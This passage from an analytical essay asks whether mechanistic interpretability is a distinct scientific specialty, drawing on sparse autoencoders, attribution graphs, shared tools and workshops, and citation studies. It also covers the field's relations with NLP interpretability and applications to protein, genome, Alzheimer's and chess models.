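Later work has found faults at almost every step. In a poorly tuned SAE, 10% to 50% of the features may hardly ever activate. A specific feature sometimes takes over part of a general one, so a feature for words that start with S may fail to activate on "short" because a feature for "short" activates instead. Most awkwardly, two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half of their features, although clear and frequent ones tend to recur.

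Two students who train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) correctly may get different features, with no known right answer to check them against, whereas students who solve the pendulum problem correctly get the same equation. Barez and colleagues therefore advise researchers to present SAE features as one valid approximate decomposition rather than as the model's true features. Researchers in the field still share the procedure for training SAEs, even after disappointing results on practical tasks, but they agree less firmly on when it has succeeded.

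### Attribution graphs

An SAE describes what a model represents at one point in the computation, but not how some features give rise to others. Emmanuel Ameisen and others at Anthropic introduced attribution graphs in 2025 to try to trace those connections for a single prompt. Lindsey and colleagues used them to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku arrives at "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas.

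The method starts by building an imitation of the model, called a replacement model. A cross-layer transcoder replaces the MLPs. Like an SAE it uses sparse features, but it learns to predict what the MLPs will output instead of rebuilding the activations it reads. Each feature reads from the stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and all later ones. The predicted output at layer $m$ is

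$$\hat{h}^{\text{out}}_{m} = \sum_{\ell \le m} \sum_{j} z^{\,j}_{\ell}\, v^{\,\ell \to m}_{j},$$

where $z^{\,j}_{\ell}$ is the strength of feature $j$ at layer $\ell$ and $v^{\,\ell \to m}_{j}$ is the direction it adds at layer $m$. Because one feature can act on many layers directly, the graph does not need a new copy of it at every layer.

The replacement imitates the original model only roughly. In an 18-layer model, its most likely next token matched the original's on only about half of the prompts. For the prompt under study, the researchers therefore fix the attention patterns and some rescaling factors at their values in the original model, and add correction terms for the transcoder's errors. The replacement then matches the original exactly, but because the match comes from the corrections, it is not evidence that the features explain the output.

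With the attention patterns fixed, each feature affects later ones in a simple linear way. The contribution of feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = z_s\, w_{st},$$

where $w_{st}$ depends on the prompt but not on the strength of $s$. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Dallas feature has strength 2 and a weight of 0.6 on a Texas feature. It contributes 1.2. If a feature for "state" contributes 0.3 and the correction terms contribute 0.1, the total input to the Texas feature is 1.6, and we can say where three quarters of it came from. The researchers calculate such contributions back from the answer to the words of the prompt, delete the weak ones, and group similar features until a person can read the graph. They then test it by altering features in the original model.

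Lindsey and colleagues reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Some of the gaps arise because the method takes attention patterns as given. A graph for ABABA could show information about B moving to the last position, but not the match with the earlier A that made it move there, which is the interesting part of an induction head. Barez and colleagues caution that researchers have mostly used small models and short texts to measure how well the replacement imitates the original.

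### Do they work as exemplars?

Researchers in the field clearly share the results on induction heads and modular addition. Barez and colleagues use induction heads as a case study in three chapters of their survey, on features, circuits and learning during training, and return each time to the sequence ABCAB. They also provide notebooks in which readers can reproduce key findings. Bau Lab, David Bau's research group, explains induction heads to learners on its website, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) treats them as a central example of circuit analysis. Later papers copy the reasoning used in the modular addition work.

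Neel Nanda has had a large part in this. He co-wrote the 2021 framework, the induction heads paper and the modular addition paper. By early 2023, when he discussed all three on the podcast AXRP (2023), he was also producing teaching material to help build the field. The shared examples may partly reflect what he chose to teach. They still fit Kuhn's account, which requires only that newcomers learn from the same cases, however those cases became standard.

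SAEs and attribution graphs are harder to classify. Newcomers learn both and apply them to new models, but both are closer to instruments than to solved problems. Newcomers also learn different standards depending on which of the four results they start with. Those who start with modular addition learn to expect the complete algorithm, while those who start with attribution graphs learn to accept a partial explanation that covers only some prompts. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour, and they complain that researchers lack common standards for judging such claims. Kuhn thought that students absorb standards together with examples, but in this field the examples have spread faster than agreement on how complete an explanation has to be.

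Another difficulty is that the best exemplars come from networks far smaller than the ones people most want to understand. Researchers hope that similar circuits appear in large models. *Unboxing the Black Box*, by Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, notes that this could allow knowledge to carry over from toy models. Recurring attention patterns and circuits give some support to the idea. But a student trained on modular addition may learn to expect a neatness that language models don't have.

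### The common tools

Standard machine learning software is designed for training networks, so Nanda wrote TransformerLens for studying their internals. Bryce Meyer later took over its maintenance. The library lets a researcher run a model such as GPT-2, record every activation, and change or delete any of them partway through the computation. It reduces activation patching from a fair amount of programming to a few lines of code. Sawant and Krejčí still described TransformerLens as a key practical tool in 2026.

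nnsight does a similar job, but works with a model's existing code instead of a specially rewritten version. It comes from Jaden Fiotto-Kaufman and others around Bau's laboratory at Northeastern University. SAELens, which Joseph Bloom started, is a library for training and studying sparse autoencoders. Neuronpedia, Johnny Lin's website, requires no programming at all. Visitors can look up a feature, read the passages that activate it, and explore attribution graphs in the browser.

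Training a good set of SAEs takes a lot of computing power, so ready-made sets matter as much as software. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope for its Gemma 2 models and Gemma Scope 2 for Gemma 3. Another team released Llama Scope for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The two Gemma collections are the main open resources for models with more than 10 billion parameters.

The best-known exercises come from ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator. Callum McDougall wrote much of the material, in which students build a transformer and then look for induction heads and other circuits in it. The programme trains people for alignment work, but anyone can use the exercises online.

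The organisers of a workshop at ICML (2024) thought that introductory guides, coding tutorials and easy-to-use software had contributed significantly to the field's rapid growth. They were hardly neutral, since Nanda was one of them, but the explanation is plausible. Their call for papers invited open-source software and listed TransformerLens beside nnsight and pyvene, another library for intervening on models, so the community's own software had not displaced tools from academic groups. Despite this easy access to shared code, the organisers still saw separate threads of work in industry and academia, each with slightly different notation and terms.

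Outsiders can generally use the tools, which are free, work on models that anyone can download, and require no membership of any forum or laboratory. The team that studied antibody models could apply SAEs to biology without joining the community first. This openness is good for the science but slightly weakens the case for a separate specialty, because theorists and biologists can now learn from the same examples as the community's own recruits.

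The tools narrow what people study, because researchers tend to choose models that already have trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Most of the evidence on how SAE variants behave comes from the Llama and Gemma families. Lack of access to models limits researchers more than lack of skill or software. Anyone with a laptop can check the modular addition result in an afternoon, but only Anthropic can rerun the Dallas experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, because it has not released the model's weights.

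## Does it have its own institutions, and does it still exchange work with other fields?

Kuhn expected a new specialty to acquire its own journals, professional society, university chairs and laboratories. Mechanistic interpretability has laboratories and frequent workshops, but it does not appear to have its own journal, society or chair. Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, so the missing journal matters less than it would in chemistry, and the workshops are the best place to start.

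### The workshops

The main workshop series began at ICML in Vienna on 27 July 2024, as a one-day event with 93 accepted papers. It returned at NeurIPS in 2025 and attracted over 600 people. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno give that figure in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, their proposal for a third workshop at ICML 2026, so they had a reason to mention high attendance.

A smaller series, New England Mechanistic Interpretability (NEMI), also began in 2024. It was easy to enter, as NEMI's *New England Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Series* (2024) asked for abstracts of no more than 500 words, on work in progress or work that had appeared elsewhere. The second meeting moved to Northeastern University (NEMI, 2025). The third, in August 2026, received over 100 submissions and drew nearly 300 people, some from well outside the region. Its host, Boston University (2026), describes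 this as significant growth.

At these meetings, people in the field hear and judge one another's work, as Kuhn's account requires. The organisers also look for reviewers within the field. Before the NeurIPS meeting, the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) asked anyone who had written a mechanistic interpretability paper to review submissions.

The main series is non-archival, however, so a paper accepted there does not count as published and its authors can send it elsewhere. The Seoul workshop welcomed papers that the main ICML conference had already accepted and papers under review at NeurIPS (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026*, 2026). Although specialists decide who presents at the workshop, general machine learning reviewers therefore often decide which work is formally published. BlackboxNLP is more independent because the Association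 for Computational Linguistics (ACL), a professional society, publishes its papers in full, most recently in *Proceedings of the 8th BlackboxNLP Workshop* (Belinkov, Mueller and colleagues, 2025).

The main series must also compete for a place at a host conference each time. ICML (2026) received 247 workshop proposals, up from about 150 the year before, and accepted 44. NEMI does not need a host conference, but most of its support comes from one part of the United States.

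### Journals, chairs and laboratories

The field's closest equivalent to a journal is the Transformer Circuits Thread, which belongs to one company. Researchers from many groups set out the field's agenda in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), which they published in Transactions on Machine Learning Research, a general machine learning journal. University researchers seem to work in ordinary departments. At Boston University, for instance, students and staff in computer science and in computing and data sciences organised the NEMI meeting.

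Laboratories are the clearest of Kuhn's signs of a separate specialty. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have interpretability teams, David Bau leads a group at Northeastern, and Goodfire is a company that specialises in interpretability. Several such groups contributed to *Open Problems*, alongside people from MIT, Harvard, Tel Aviv University and King's College London.

Some of these laboratories remain close to alignment. *Open Problems* also has contributors from MATS and from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) treats mechanistic interpretability as one branch of the companies' safety work. A company may also pay for a team because it expects useful results, whether or not the team practises a distinct science. The laboratories therefore show that employers value the work, but this is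 not enough to meet Kuhn's test.

### Why publication counts mislead

Database searches make the field look tiny. *Unboxing the Black Box* reports that a search for "mechanistic interpretability" in Web of Science, a large index of academic literature, returned three publications for 2022, nine for 2023 and 23 for 2024. A search for "explainable artificial intelligence", the usual name for the wider effort to make AI decisions understandable, returned 1,963 for 2024.

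The count of 23 papers must be far below the true size of the field, since the Vienna workshop alone accepted four times as many that year. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, who ran the search, explain that it misses everything on blogs and forums, as well as papers that do not use the label, sometimes because their authors have never heard of it. It also picks up unrelated papers, because biologists, physicists and engineers all speak of mechanistic explanations. This second problem was worst in the medical database PubMed, where one result was a study of brain tumours that combined machine learning with mechanistic models of the disease.

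Adding "machine learning" to the search removes some irrelevant papers but also some relevant ones. The totals are also inconsistent. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka report elsewhere in the article that a search for the phrase in April 2025 returned only 24 papers, although their figures for 2022, 2023 and 2024 add up to 35.

*Mapping Technical Safety Research* started from organisations instead of search terms and found 19 mechanistic interpretability papers from AI companies. This avoids the problem of the label, but it leaves out the universities and independent researchers who make up much of the field. Interest has clearly grown fast, as the workshops also suggest, but none of these numbers measures the size of the community or how separate it is.

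### The quarrel with NLP interpretability

Until 2023, the mechanistic interpretability and NLP interpretability communities had little contact. Some alignment researchers argued against academic publication because they feared it would speed up the development of dangerous AI. Saphra and Wiegreffe suggest that people on the alignment forums may have mistaken NLP researchers' absence for lack of interest, when many of those researchers did not know that a new community was growing there.

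Once the newcomers began to publish at conferences, NLP researchers complained on social media about how little of their work the papers cited. Yonatan Belinkov, the BlackboxNLP founder, welcomed one paper on reading and controlling a model's representations as important, but wrote that it failed to engage with about five years of research, including direct precedents and better baselines. Jacob Andreas was "excited to see" that it was again the time of year "when we reinvent probing". Yoav Artzi thought that a result about word meanings was probably not new, though current models probably did the task much better than older ones. In 2024 Tim Davidson found it both exciting and worrying to watch the community rediscover that representations can form complicated surfaces, and he recommended earlier work that would let people "skip some steps".

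Belinkov's complaint is the most specific of these, but the paper it criticises may not have come from the mechanistic interpretability community. Andy Zou, Dan Hendrycks and others wrote the paper and called their approach representation engineering. The organisers of the Vienna workshop listed that approach among the "strong non-mechanistic baselines" that mechanistic methods ought to beat. NLP researchers evidently saw the newcomers as one group, though some of the newcomers saw at least two. The general complaint still stands, because other critics criticised other work.

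Mechanistic interpretability researchers defended their field partly by appealing to its culture. Nanda had already written in his 2022 guide that the field "feels distinct", which he attributed to its culture, research taste and way of weighing evidence. Andreas was less flattering in 2024, writing that the distinction seemed to be mainly one of the authors' social networks. Kuhn would have taken research taste more seriously, since he thought scientists can share values and still weigh them differently.

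Another defence was that detailed accounts of mechanisms gave deeper insight than NLP methods did. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka report this argument without naming anyone who made it, but the work on induction heads is a good example to support it. Saphra and Wiegreffe accept that this work went beyond earlier studies of individual attention heads by explaining how pairs of heads work together. They add that NLP interpretability researchers found this exciting.

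At a 2023 BlackboxNLP panel on the divide, Nanda agreed that mechanistic interpretability researchers had begun to engage with general machine learning conferences but not with the specialised NLP tracks and workshops. They were deterred partly by an ACL policy, since dropped, that restricted when authors could post drafts online. Belinkov had publicly asked them to submit to the NLP venues even if they disagreed with other approaches.

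This was a quarrel about credit and reading habits. The NLP researchers who said "this isn't new" thought they understood the work well enough to recognise it as their own, whereas the communication breakdowns Kuhn described arise from misunderstanding. Someone who believes in a deeper divide could reply that the critics only thought they recognised the work, because they had forced new ideas into old categories. To support that reply, they would need an example of a claim that NLP researchers misunderstood, and neither account of the quarrel contains one. The two groups had separate forums, conferences and reading lists, so they were socially isolated but could still understand each other's work.

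### What citation studies can tell

The largest relevant citation study, *From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024), examines whether research on interpretability and analysis influences the rest of NLP. The researchers collected every paper from the two leading NLP conferences, ACL and EMNLP, from 2018 to 2023, of which 477 were interpretability papers. They then added all the papers that these cited or that cited them, for a total of 185,384. A classifier guessed the subject of the added papers from their titles and abstracts. It separated interpretability from other subjects with 78% accuracy on one test set and 88% on another.

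Most citations to interpretability papers came from outside interpretability. A random interpretability paper from 2023 had a 57.1% chance of being cited more than a random machine translation paper from the same year. To measure how well papers connect different parts of NLP, Mosbach and colleagues calculated how often each paper lies on the shortest chain of citations between two others. The median interpretability paper scored higher than the median paper on any other subject except large language models.

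Mosbach and colleagues also surveyed 138 people in NLP, 61% of whom did not work on interpretability. Of those outsiders, 60% said that interpretability gave them research ideas. Only nine of the 138 said that it did not affect their work. People who like the subject are probably overrepresented, since respondents chose to answer a survey about it. However, 28 of the 50 most cited papers on other subjects showed no strong influence from any interpretability paper.

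The finding about outside citations is less impressive than it sounds, because interpretability is a small part of NLP and most of its citations would come from outside even if authors chose their references at random. Mosbach and colleagues acknowledge that interpretability does not stand out from other NLP subjects on this measure.

More importantly, their study mostly measures the older community. They left out BlackboxNLP and the places where the mechanistic interpretability community mainly published: the main machine learning conferences, LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and company blogs. Some of that community's work still appeared in the study. Among influential papers, Mosbach and colleagues found that NLP researchers had begun describing model components as reading from and writing to a residual stream, an idea from Anthropic's 2021 framework. At least some of the newcomers' ideas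 had therefore reached NLP by the spring of 2024, when the survey took place.

A better measure of isolation compares actual citations with what chance would produce. For two fields $A$ and $B$, one can calculate

$$P_{A \to B} = \frac{\text{share of } A\text{'s citations that go to } B}{\text{share of all papers that belong to } B}.$$

*How Does Research Evolve?* (2026) compares citations within and between NLP, machine learning and computer vision from 2015 to 2024 with the number expected if researchers picked papers at random. Papers in each field cite that field 2.1 to 2.7 times as often as chance would predict. If a field produced a fifth of all papers, for example, between 42% and 54% of its citations would go to its own work. Citations between fields are mostly well below chance. Only citations from vision to machine learning come close to it, and NLP is comparatively isolated from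 both of the other fields.

These results suggest another explanation for the quarrel. Mechanistic interpretability researchers published at machine learning conferences, and machine learning researchers as a whole cite NLP less than chance would predict. The newcomers may have missed NLP interpretability work partly because they had joined a field whose researchers tend to overlook NLP in general.

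No one seems to have calculated the figure for mechanistic interpretability itself. Roytburg and Miller's network of 6,442 papers on AI safety and AI ethics shows that it would be possible in principle. Researchers in those two camps are also further apart in chains of co-authorship. But someone would first have to decide which papers belong to the mechanistic interpretability community, and using the narrow cultural definition would partly determine the answer.

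### Signs of a merger

By 2025, methods that the newcomers had made popular were common at BlackboxNLP. Its *Accepted Papers* for that year include CE-Bench, a test of how interpretable a sparse autoencoder's features are. CE-Bench compares the autoencoder's responses to pairs of contrasting stories, and its results agree fairly well with an existing benchmark. Another paper describes circuit-tracer, an open-source library that finds circuits made of features and works with Neuronpedia.

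A third example, PrivacyScalpel, uses sparse autoencoders to address the problem that language models sometimes memorise and reveal personal information. The researchers fine-tuned two models on a public collection of emails from Enron, a bankrupt company, and located the layers that represented private details. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on those layers and suppressed the relevant features. Leakage of email addresses fell from 5.15% to zero, while the models kept over 99.4% of their usefulness on other tasks.

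Some of this work draws on both traditions. One BlackboxNLP paper examined how Google's Gemma 2 continues sentences such as "the man hit the thief with a...", where the last phrase could describe the hitting ("with a stick") or the thief ("with a beard"). The researchers searched for attention heads that favoured the first kind of continuation, and shifted the balance by rescaling the output of a single head. The question comes from linguistics, and the method is a basic technique in mechanistic interpretability.

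Papers like these show that methods have crossed over, but not necessarily that the mechanistic interpretability community now sends its work to NLP venues. The people who organise meetings are better evidence of contact. Mor Geva and Atticus Geiger, who both have roots in NLP interpretability, helped to organise the Vienna workshop, and Naomi Saphra spoke on its panel. Sarah Wiegreffe, who published a history of the divide with Saphra in 2024, helped to organise the 2025 workshop at NeurIPS.

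The workshops have also widened their scope. In 2025 the organisers invited any work that uses a network's internal states to understand it, which is close to the broad technical definition of "mechanistic". Their last call before the deadline, Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's *Reminder* (2025), advertised an "Expanded Scope". NEMI listed probes and feature attribution among the topics for its 2026 meeting, although Olah had coined the field's name to distinguish his work from saliency maps, one kind of feature attribution. Part of the crowd of 600 came to a meeting for interpretability researchers in general, so its size is poor evidence that a narrower community has separated.

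The 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues has a similarly mixed list of authors. Saphra, Geva, Hassan Sajjad and Yanai Elazar had all published in NLP interpretability, while Fazl Barez had organised the Vienna workshop with Nanda. Stella Biderman leads research at EleutherAI, an open-source AI group, and Yoshua Bengio is one of the founders of deep learning. They describe scattered communities converging under one name, but they took part in that convergence and had reason to want it. Their collaboration is stronger evidence than their account, especially as Saphra had been more doubtful about the convergence two years earlier.

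The two communities are also beginning to share worries about standards. BlackboxNLP's *Call for Papers* for 2026 includes a special track on whether interpretability results can be reproduced. The call cites evidence that popular methods can give plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The programme for IPAM's *Foundations of Interpretability* (2026), a week-long meeting at a mathematics institute in Los Angeles, raises the same worry.

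### An offer from deep learning theorists

Theorists have approached the field from another direction. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, argue that a mathematical science of training is emerging, which they call learning mechanics. Its starting point is the rule by which a network's weights $\theta$ change at each step of training,

$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta\, \nabla \mathcal{L}\left(\theta^{(t)}\right),$$

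where $\mathcal{L}$ measures the network's error and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Researchers know this rule exactly, and can record every weight along the way. The difficulty is that the rule, the data and the network's design interact in complicated ways.

Simon and colleagues want learning mechanics to predict overall quantities, such as how performance improves with a network's size, much as the physics of gases predicts pressure without following each molecule. Mechanistic interpretability researchers usually want to know what particular components do. Simon and colleagues therefore compare learning mechanics to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology. They expect the two approaches to support each other and urge the two communities to work together.

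Some exchange of this kind already takes place. Muşat and colleagues used the theorists' approach to prove a result about how induction heads, one of the field's standard examples, emerge during training. Eric Michaud co-wrote both *Open Problems* and the theorists' paper. In February 2026, UC San Diego hosted a workshop that presented interpretability as increasingly important to theoretical computer science (UC San Diego, 2026).

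The offer is evidence of separation as well as exchange, because Simon and colleagues call mechanistic interpretability a "developing discipline" and address its researchers as members of another community. Physicists and biologists have long collaborated without becoming one field, because they ask different questions about the same matter. If the analogy is right, mechanistic interpretability could stay distinct from deep learning theory while using its results, but so far the analogy mostly describes what the theorists hope will happen.

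### Separation or merger

Mechanistic interpretability is harder to separate from NLP interpretability, because researchers in both ask many of the same questions about the same models. In 2024, Saphra and Wiegreffe found that NLP researchers made more use of linguistics and of automata theory, the mathematics of simple abstract machines, while the newer mechanistic community concentrated on circuits and on how abilities develop during training. The newer community also tended to follow Anthropic. Its members published many similar papers after the company's first results with sparse autoencoders in 2023, although NLP researchers had worked on sparse representations since at least 2018. Because its members take their problems from the same laboratory, the community looks quite like a specialty. By 2025, however, researchers were presenting papers on sparse autoencoders at BlackboxNLP, so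 the same results were influencing both communities.

Part of this convergence may be superficial, since the label attracts students and grants, and an NLP researcher can adopt it without changing anything else. But joint papers, shared committees and common methods are also evidence of convergence, and they take more effort than a change of label. On balance, the evidence suggests that a merger with NLP interpretability is more likely than a lasting split.

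The merger is lopsided, though. There is good evidence that NLP interpretability researchers have joined the newcomers' workshops and adopted their methods, but much less evidence that the newcomers have moved into NLP venues. This does not fit Kuhn's account, in which a new field forms between older ones and then stays separate from them. It is also not simply a parent field reabsorbing an offshoot, because the newer group has supplied the name and many of the current methods. If a specialty is forming, it is more likely to consist of interpretability researchers in general than of the community that came to language models through alignment. Even that larger group still relies on machine learning conferences to host its main workshop and publish much of its work.

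## Who works on it for reasons other than AI safety?

Researchers who use mechanistic interpretability outside AI safety usually want to extract what a model has learned about the world or to build a better model. Many recent examples come from biology, where neural networks have become good at predicting the properties of proteins and DNA, but biologists know little about how the networks do it.

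### Features in a protein model

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. Protein language models learn patterns in these strings much as other language models learn patterns in text. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on a small version of one such model, ESM-2, expanding the 320 neurons in each of its six layers into 10,420 features.

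Biology has an advantage over ordinary language here, because researchers can check features against existing records. Simon and Zou used Swiss-Prot, a database that records what the parts of known proteins do, and tested each feature against 433 concepts, such as types of binding site. They scored the matches by combining precision $P$, the share of a feature's activations that fall on the concept, with recall $R$, the share of the concept that the feature finds:

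$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

One feature shows why Simon and Zou had to adjust this score. It activates on just two positions in a tyrosine recombinase domain, a section of protein hundreds of amino acids long. It made no mistakes on the 45 examples in the test set, so $P = 1$, but it found only 1.1% of the amino acids, which gives an $F_1$ of about 0.02. Simon and Zou therefore measured recall by domain. Since the feature found all 45 domains, its recall and $F_1$ both rose to 1. This seems reasonable, though it counts a feature as a detector of the whole domain when the feature may recognise only a small part of it.

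With a threshold of 0.5, up to 2,548 features in a layer matched a concept, compared with at most 46 neurons. The autoencoder's advantage is smaller than these counts suggest, because it has about 33 times as many features as the layer has neurons. At best, about 24% of features and 14% of neurons matched a concept. The features did cover many more concepts, 143 compared with 15.

Simon and Zou's control experiment is a better argument for the features. They shuffled the model's weights and trained another autoencoder on the shuffled model. None of its features matched a Swiss-Prot concept, although hundreds matched individual types of amino acid, which are directly readable from the input. The biological features therefore depend on what ESM-2 learned in training. This check matters because some popular interpretability methods fail it.

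Fewer than 20% of the features matched anything in Swiss-Prot. For other features, Simon and Zou asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write descriptions and then predict how strongly each feature would activate on new proteins. The median correlation between predicted and actual activation was 0.72. They also used features to suggest labels missing from Swiss-Prot.

Other protein researchers have taken up the approach. According to *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026), InterPLM has since appeared in *Nature Methods*. The enzyme study uses a much larger protein model and 16,384 features, all of which GPT-5 described. Those descriptions are hypotheses, whereas matching a feature to Swiss-Prot compares it with a record made for another purpose.

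Adams et al. (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, treat features with no known function as possible clues to unknown biological mechanisms. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* looks for what makes nanobodies (small antibody fragments) stable when heated. Some features matched known causes of stability, such as disulfide bonds, and others pointed to amino acids not previously linked to stability. Only laboratory work can show whether those amino acids affect stability.

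### Viral DNA in a genome model

Goodfire, the interpretability company, worked with the Arc Institute to train sparse autoencoders on Evo 2, a language model of DNA from all domains of life. Goodfire had developed the techniques for ordinary language models. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Nature, 2026) reports features for several biological structures, including prophages (viruses that have inserted their DNA into a bacterium's genome) and the boundaries between exons and introns (the parts of a gene that a cell keeps and the parts it cuts out).

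Because the model and the autoencoder are available to others, an independent team could test the prophage feature. *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for finding prophages, reports that the feature identified them cleanly in some genomes but was noisy or activated in the wrong places in others. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, the feature scored 0.636 on average, and a classifier built on Evo 2 scored 0.680. The feature evidently carries information about prophages, but a biologist who only wants to find them would do better with the classifier.

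In a broader comparison, however, *Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* found that features from Evo 2 were more interpretable than the model's raw activations in 42 of 55 tests on human genome annotations.

### A possible blood test for Alzheimer's disease

Companies also pay for interpretability. Goodfire describes a project for Prima Mente, an AI neuroscience company whose model Pleiades analyzes DNA fragments in blood. A classifier that used Pleiades could detect Alzheimer's disease, but before Prima Mente could seek regulatory approval, it needed to know which of many possible signals to test in the laboratory.

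*Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes how Goodfire narrowed down possible biomarkers by training a sparse autoencoder on the last layer of the Pleiades model and estimating how much each feature contributed to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with the length of the DNA fragments. This was surprising because earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to methylation, a chemical change to DNA, but not to fragment length.

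Goodfire then tested fragment length without the large model. It calculated seven measures of length in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidates, and kept the 11 that were most consistently useful. A simple statistical model used these 11 to tell patients from healthy people. Its score was the probability that it would rank a random patient above a random healthy person, so guessing would give 0.5.

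The training data came from 81 people, about half of whom had Alzheimer's, and the test data came from a separate group of 25. Fragment length scored 0.78 on the test, and methylation scored 0.55 under the same procedure. A combined model scored 0.84. It scored only 0.51 on Parkinson's disease, which suggests it was not just detecting brain disease in general.

Twenty-five people are too few for firm conclusions. The 95% confidence intervals, 0.56 to 0.95 for fragment length and 0.29 to 0.79 for methylation, overlap substantially. Fragment length might also reflect how the samples were collected rather than the disease. Goodfire acknowledges both problems and calls the work an early proof of concept. Its *Life Sciences* page for potential customers makes a stronger claim, advertising "the first major finding in the natural sciences" to come from reverse-engineering such a model.

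Goodfire also says the project gave Prima Mente ideas for improving the model's design. Because Goodfire is describing its own product, its account is weak evidence that the product works, but better evidence of demand for interpretability from people whose main concern is not AI safety. Goodfire has a similar collaboration with the Mayo Clinic, a hospital group, on models of the genome.

### Chess lessons for grandmasters

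AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched its network for ideas that human experts did not have, then tried to teach them to grandmasters (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*).

They began with the search that AlphaZero carries out before each move. For a given position, it produces a preferred sequence of moves and some worse ones. If a concept explains the preference, it should be more strongly present in the better sequence. The researchers therefore looked for a direction $v$ in the network's activations such that

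$$v \cdot z_t^{+} \geq v \cdot z_t^{-}$$

at each step $t$, where $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the activations for the better and worse sequences. They favoured directions that used few neurons.

Schut and colleagues tested whether the directions they found could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero. As the student, they chose a version that agreed with the finished one on fewer than 20% of the relevant positions. This test eliminated 97.6% of the directions. A student that trained on examples of a concept improved more than one that trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The researchers then removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts because AlphaZero's games did not represent them better than grandmasters' games did.

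Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the human test. They tried a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. In total they solved 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 (47%) afterward. All four improved, one from 0 of 12 to 5 of 12 and another only from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15.

In one puzzle, AlphaZero, playing White, moves a bishop to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, then retreats the bishop. The advanced pawn weakens the black king, though the maneuver looks pointless. White can later give up its queen for a knight and a bishop, a bad exchange by the usual rules, and still have the better position. The grandmaster had played the natural bishop move and missed this plan.

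Schut and colleagues accept that the players may have improved because the lesson prompted them to look for stranger moves in general, rather than because they learned a concept. They ruled out a similar explanation for the student networks by training some on random positions, but they had no comparison group of grandmasters. They also tested only four players and used different puzzles before and after the lesson, so the result is little more than a promising demonstration.

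The study is mechanistic interpretability in the broad technical sense, since it works with a network's activations, but its researchers present it as concept discovery. One of them, Been Kim, also co-wrote the 2018 paper that tested saliency maps on networks with random weights. Another, Thomas McGrath, now works at Goodfire. Neighbouring groups therefore also extract knowledge from networks, though people move between them and the mechanistic interpretability community.

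### Language, curiosity and stated motives

Researchers looked inside language models for linguistic reasons, as in the early studies of grammatical agreement, before the mechanistic interpretability community turned to language. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that some academics connected to the newer community have also promoted tools from linguistics and cognitive science. Their examples include CausalGym, a 2024 benchmark that applies causal interpretability methods to linguistic tasks. Findings about a network do not necessarily apply to people, who may process the same sentence differently.

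Researchers' published reasons often overlap, which makes it harder to say how many have each motive. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno justified their proposed 2026 workshop by saying that not knowing how networks work causes problems for both safety and scientific understanding. Simon and colleagues, who are deep learning theorists, divide their reasons for wanting a theory of learning into scientific, practical and safety reasons. One scientific reason is their hope that it will help explain biological intelligence, much as work on steam engines led to thermodynamics. Their subject is training, but many of the same reasons apply to interpretability.

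*Unboxing the Black Box* gives safety and trust as the field's primary goal, though Kowalska and Kwaśnicka also want to study networks as scientific objects. They say the mechanistic and NLP interpretability communities share the goal of AI safety, citing Saphra and Wiegreffe, but this goes further than their source. Saphra and Wiegreffe say both communities are motivated by social responsibility, curiosity and the wish to improve their tools, and attribute the concern with catastrophic risk to many people in the mechanistic community.

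Statements like these show that researchers have several motives, but not how many researchers hold each one. They may also reflect what reviewers, donors or customers want to hear. A better guide to motive is what researchers would do without support from alignment.

### If alignment researchers lost interest

In 2024, some alignment researchers were already questioning the value of mechanistic interpretability. Saphra and Wiegreffe expected that if the alignment community turned away from the field, many researchers might leave and some of the charitable funding might disappear. They thought others would probably carry on out of scientific curiosity and a belief that people should understand the tools they use.

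This prediction has not yet been properly tested, because the alignment field has not withdrawn its support. Coefficient Giving's recent grants cover many kinds of work on transformative AI, so it is not possible to tell from their total how much went to interpretability. AI companies still employ interpretability teams, and alignment programmes still train newcomers. Work on proteins, genomes and medical models has grown alongside the safety research. Interpretability clearly has other users, but it is unclear whether they would replace alignment's support.

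Survival without that support would be much stronger evidence of a separate specialty than growth with it. A simple calculation shows why. Let $S$ be the hypothesis that mechanistic interpretability is a separate specialty, $B$ the hypothesis that it is a well-funded branch of alignment, and $E$ some new evidence. Then

$$\frac{P(S \mid E)}{P(B \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid S)}{P(E \mid B)} \times \frac{P(S)}{P(B)}.$$

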